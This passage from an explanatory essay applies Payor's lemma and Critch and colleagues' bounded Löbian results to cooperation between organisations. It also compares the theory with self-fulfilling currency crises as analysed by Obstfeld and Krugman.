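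Payor's lemma suggests a better document. Suppose each organisation's policy is to cooperate once inspectors establish the conditional *if they established that both will cooperate, both would*. The inspectors can work this out from the two policies. If they had established cooperation, they would also have established the conditional, so both policies would take effect. This reasoning establishes the conditional, so both organisations cooperate. No step refers to the document. A reply to *Comparing Payor and Löb* likens the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do, an easier decision than donating unconditionally.

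Both documents still assume that the organisations reason somewhat like proof systems. Critch and colleagues list what the bounded theorem requires of a reasoner, and an organisation meets some of these conditions better than others:

| Requirement | Does an organisation meet it? |
|---|---|
| A language for numbers, computations and abbreviations | Yes. Its staff can use mathematics and define terms. |
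| A process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs | Partly. Audits and legal reviews follow rules, but many decisions rest on judgement. |
| A way to refer to derivations and their cost | Partly. It can cite a report and budget for a review, but only estimate the cost. |
| A check of any derivation at a cost proportional to its length | Plausible for a written audit, but not for an executive's hunch. |

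Critch and colleagues argue that these abilities are features of general intelligence, because a reasoner that lacks one of them would get better at deduction by gaining it. That is a reason to expect them in a well-designed reasoner, but it doesn't show that a company has them. The company must also act on its conclusion every time, as DUPOC does once it finds a proof, but a board of directors can change its mind.

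### Self-fulfilling beliefs without proofs

Critch and colleagues connect their theorems to the self-fulfilling prophecies that social scientists study, such as currency crises. If traders expect a government to devalue its currency, they sell it. The central bank may then run out of reserves defending the exchange rate and have to devalue. If the traders had expected the rate to hold, they wouldn't have sold, and the rate might have held.

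Maurice Obstfeld showed in 1986 how a crisis of this kind could be purely self-fulfilling. Paul Krugman argued ten years later that the crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence for this than some researchers claimed. He wrote that it is hard to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

Crises like these don't need a Löbian proof. The traders' belief can come from a rumour or a newspaper and still cause a crisis if it makes them sell. We also can't use Löb's theorem to predict which belief they will form. "There will be a crisis" and "there will be no crisis" can both be self-fulfilling in the ordinary sense, but if S is consistent, at most one of them can be self-fulfilling in the stricter sense that Löb's theorem requires.
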